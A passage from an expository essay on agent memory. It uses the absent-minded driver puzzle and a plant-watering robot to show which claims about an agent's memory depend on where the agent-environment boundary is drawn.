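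McGregor and colleagues also consider agents with limited memory, using a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. Suppose a motorway has two exits that look the same, and only the second leads home. A driver who can't remember whether he has passed the first exit will never get home if he follows a fixed rule. His best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. They show that in a case like this, an observer can't describe the agent as updating beliefs by their version of the standard rational rule.

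But suppose the driver can fold down the sun visor at the first exit, and takes the exit whenever he sees it already folded down. He now always gets home, wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment. We can count the visor as part of the driver and say he has gained a memory, or count it as part of the environment and say he is still forgetful but has a useful car.

### Claims that survive

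The plant robot shows which claims change with the boundary. Suppose that the cup is completely reliable unless someone else touches it:

| Claim about the robot | Agent is the controller | Agent is the controller and the cup |
|---|---|---|
| internal memory of watering the plant | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| external memory of watering the plant | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| effective memory of watering the plant | 1 bit | 1 bit |
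| always responds in the same way to the same observation | yes | no |
| waters the plant exactly once | yes | yes |
| waters it again if someone rights the cup | yes | yes |

The fourth row changes because the controller observes the cup, but the larger agent does not. The last row is true under either boundary, although we would say that someone had changed the environment in one case and tampered with the agent's memory in the other.

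Claims about what happens, or about what would happen if someone changed a particular object, generally hold wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment. So do measurements of specific physical objects. For example, the lamp carries 0.53 bits about the toss whether or not we count it as part of the robot. But whether an agent is memoryless, how many internal states it has, and which function it computes from observations to actions depend on the boundary, so claims about these need to specify it.

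Some weaker claims about capacity also hold wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Moving the boundary outwards to include more objects can never reduce the agent's internal memory. In a world with only finitely many configurations, every agent is a finite-state agent.

We can reliably compare the memory of two agents only if we use the same kind of boundary for both. Suppose one robot keeps a thousand bits on a chip, and another keeps the same number on a notepad in its tray. If we count the chip but not the notepad, the first robot has far more memory. If we count everything inside the casing, the two robots have equal memory. If we count only the processor that runs each robot's rules, neither robot's thousand bits are included.
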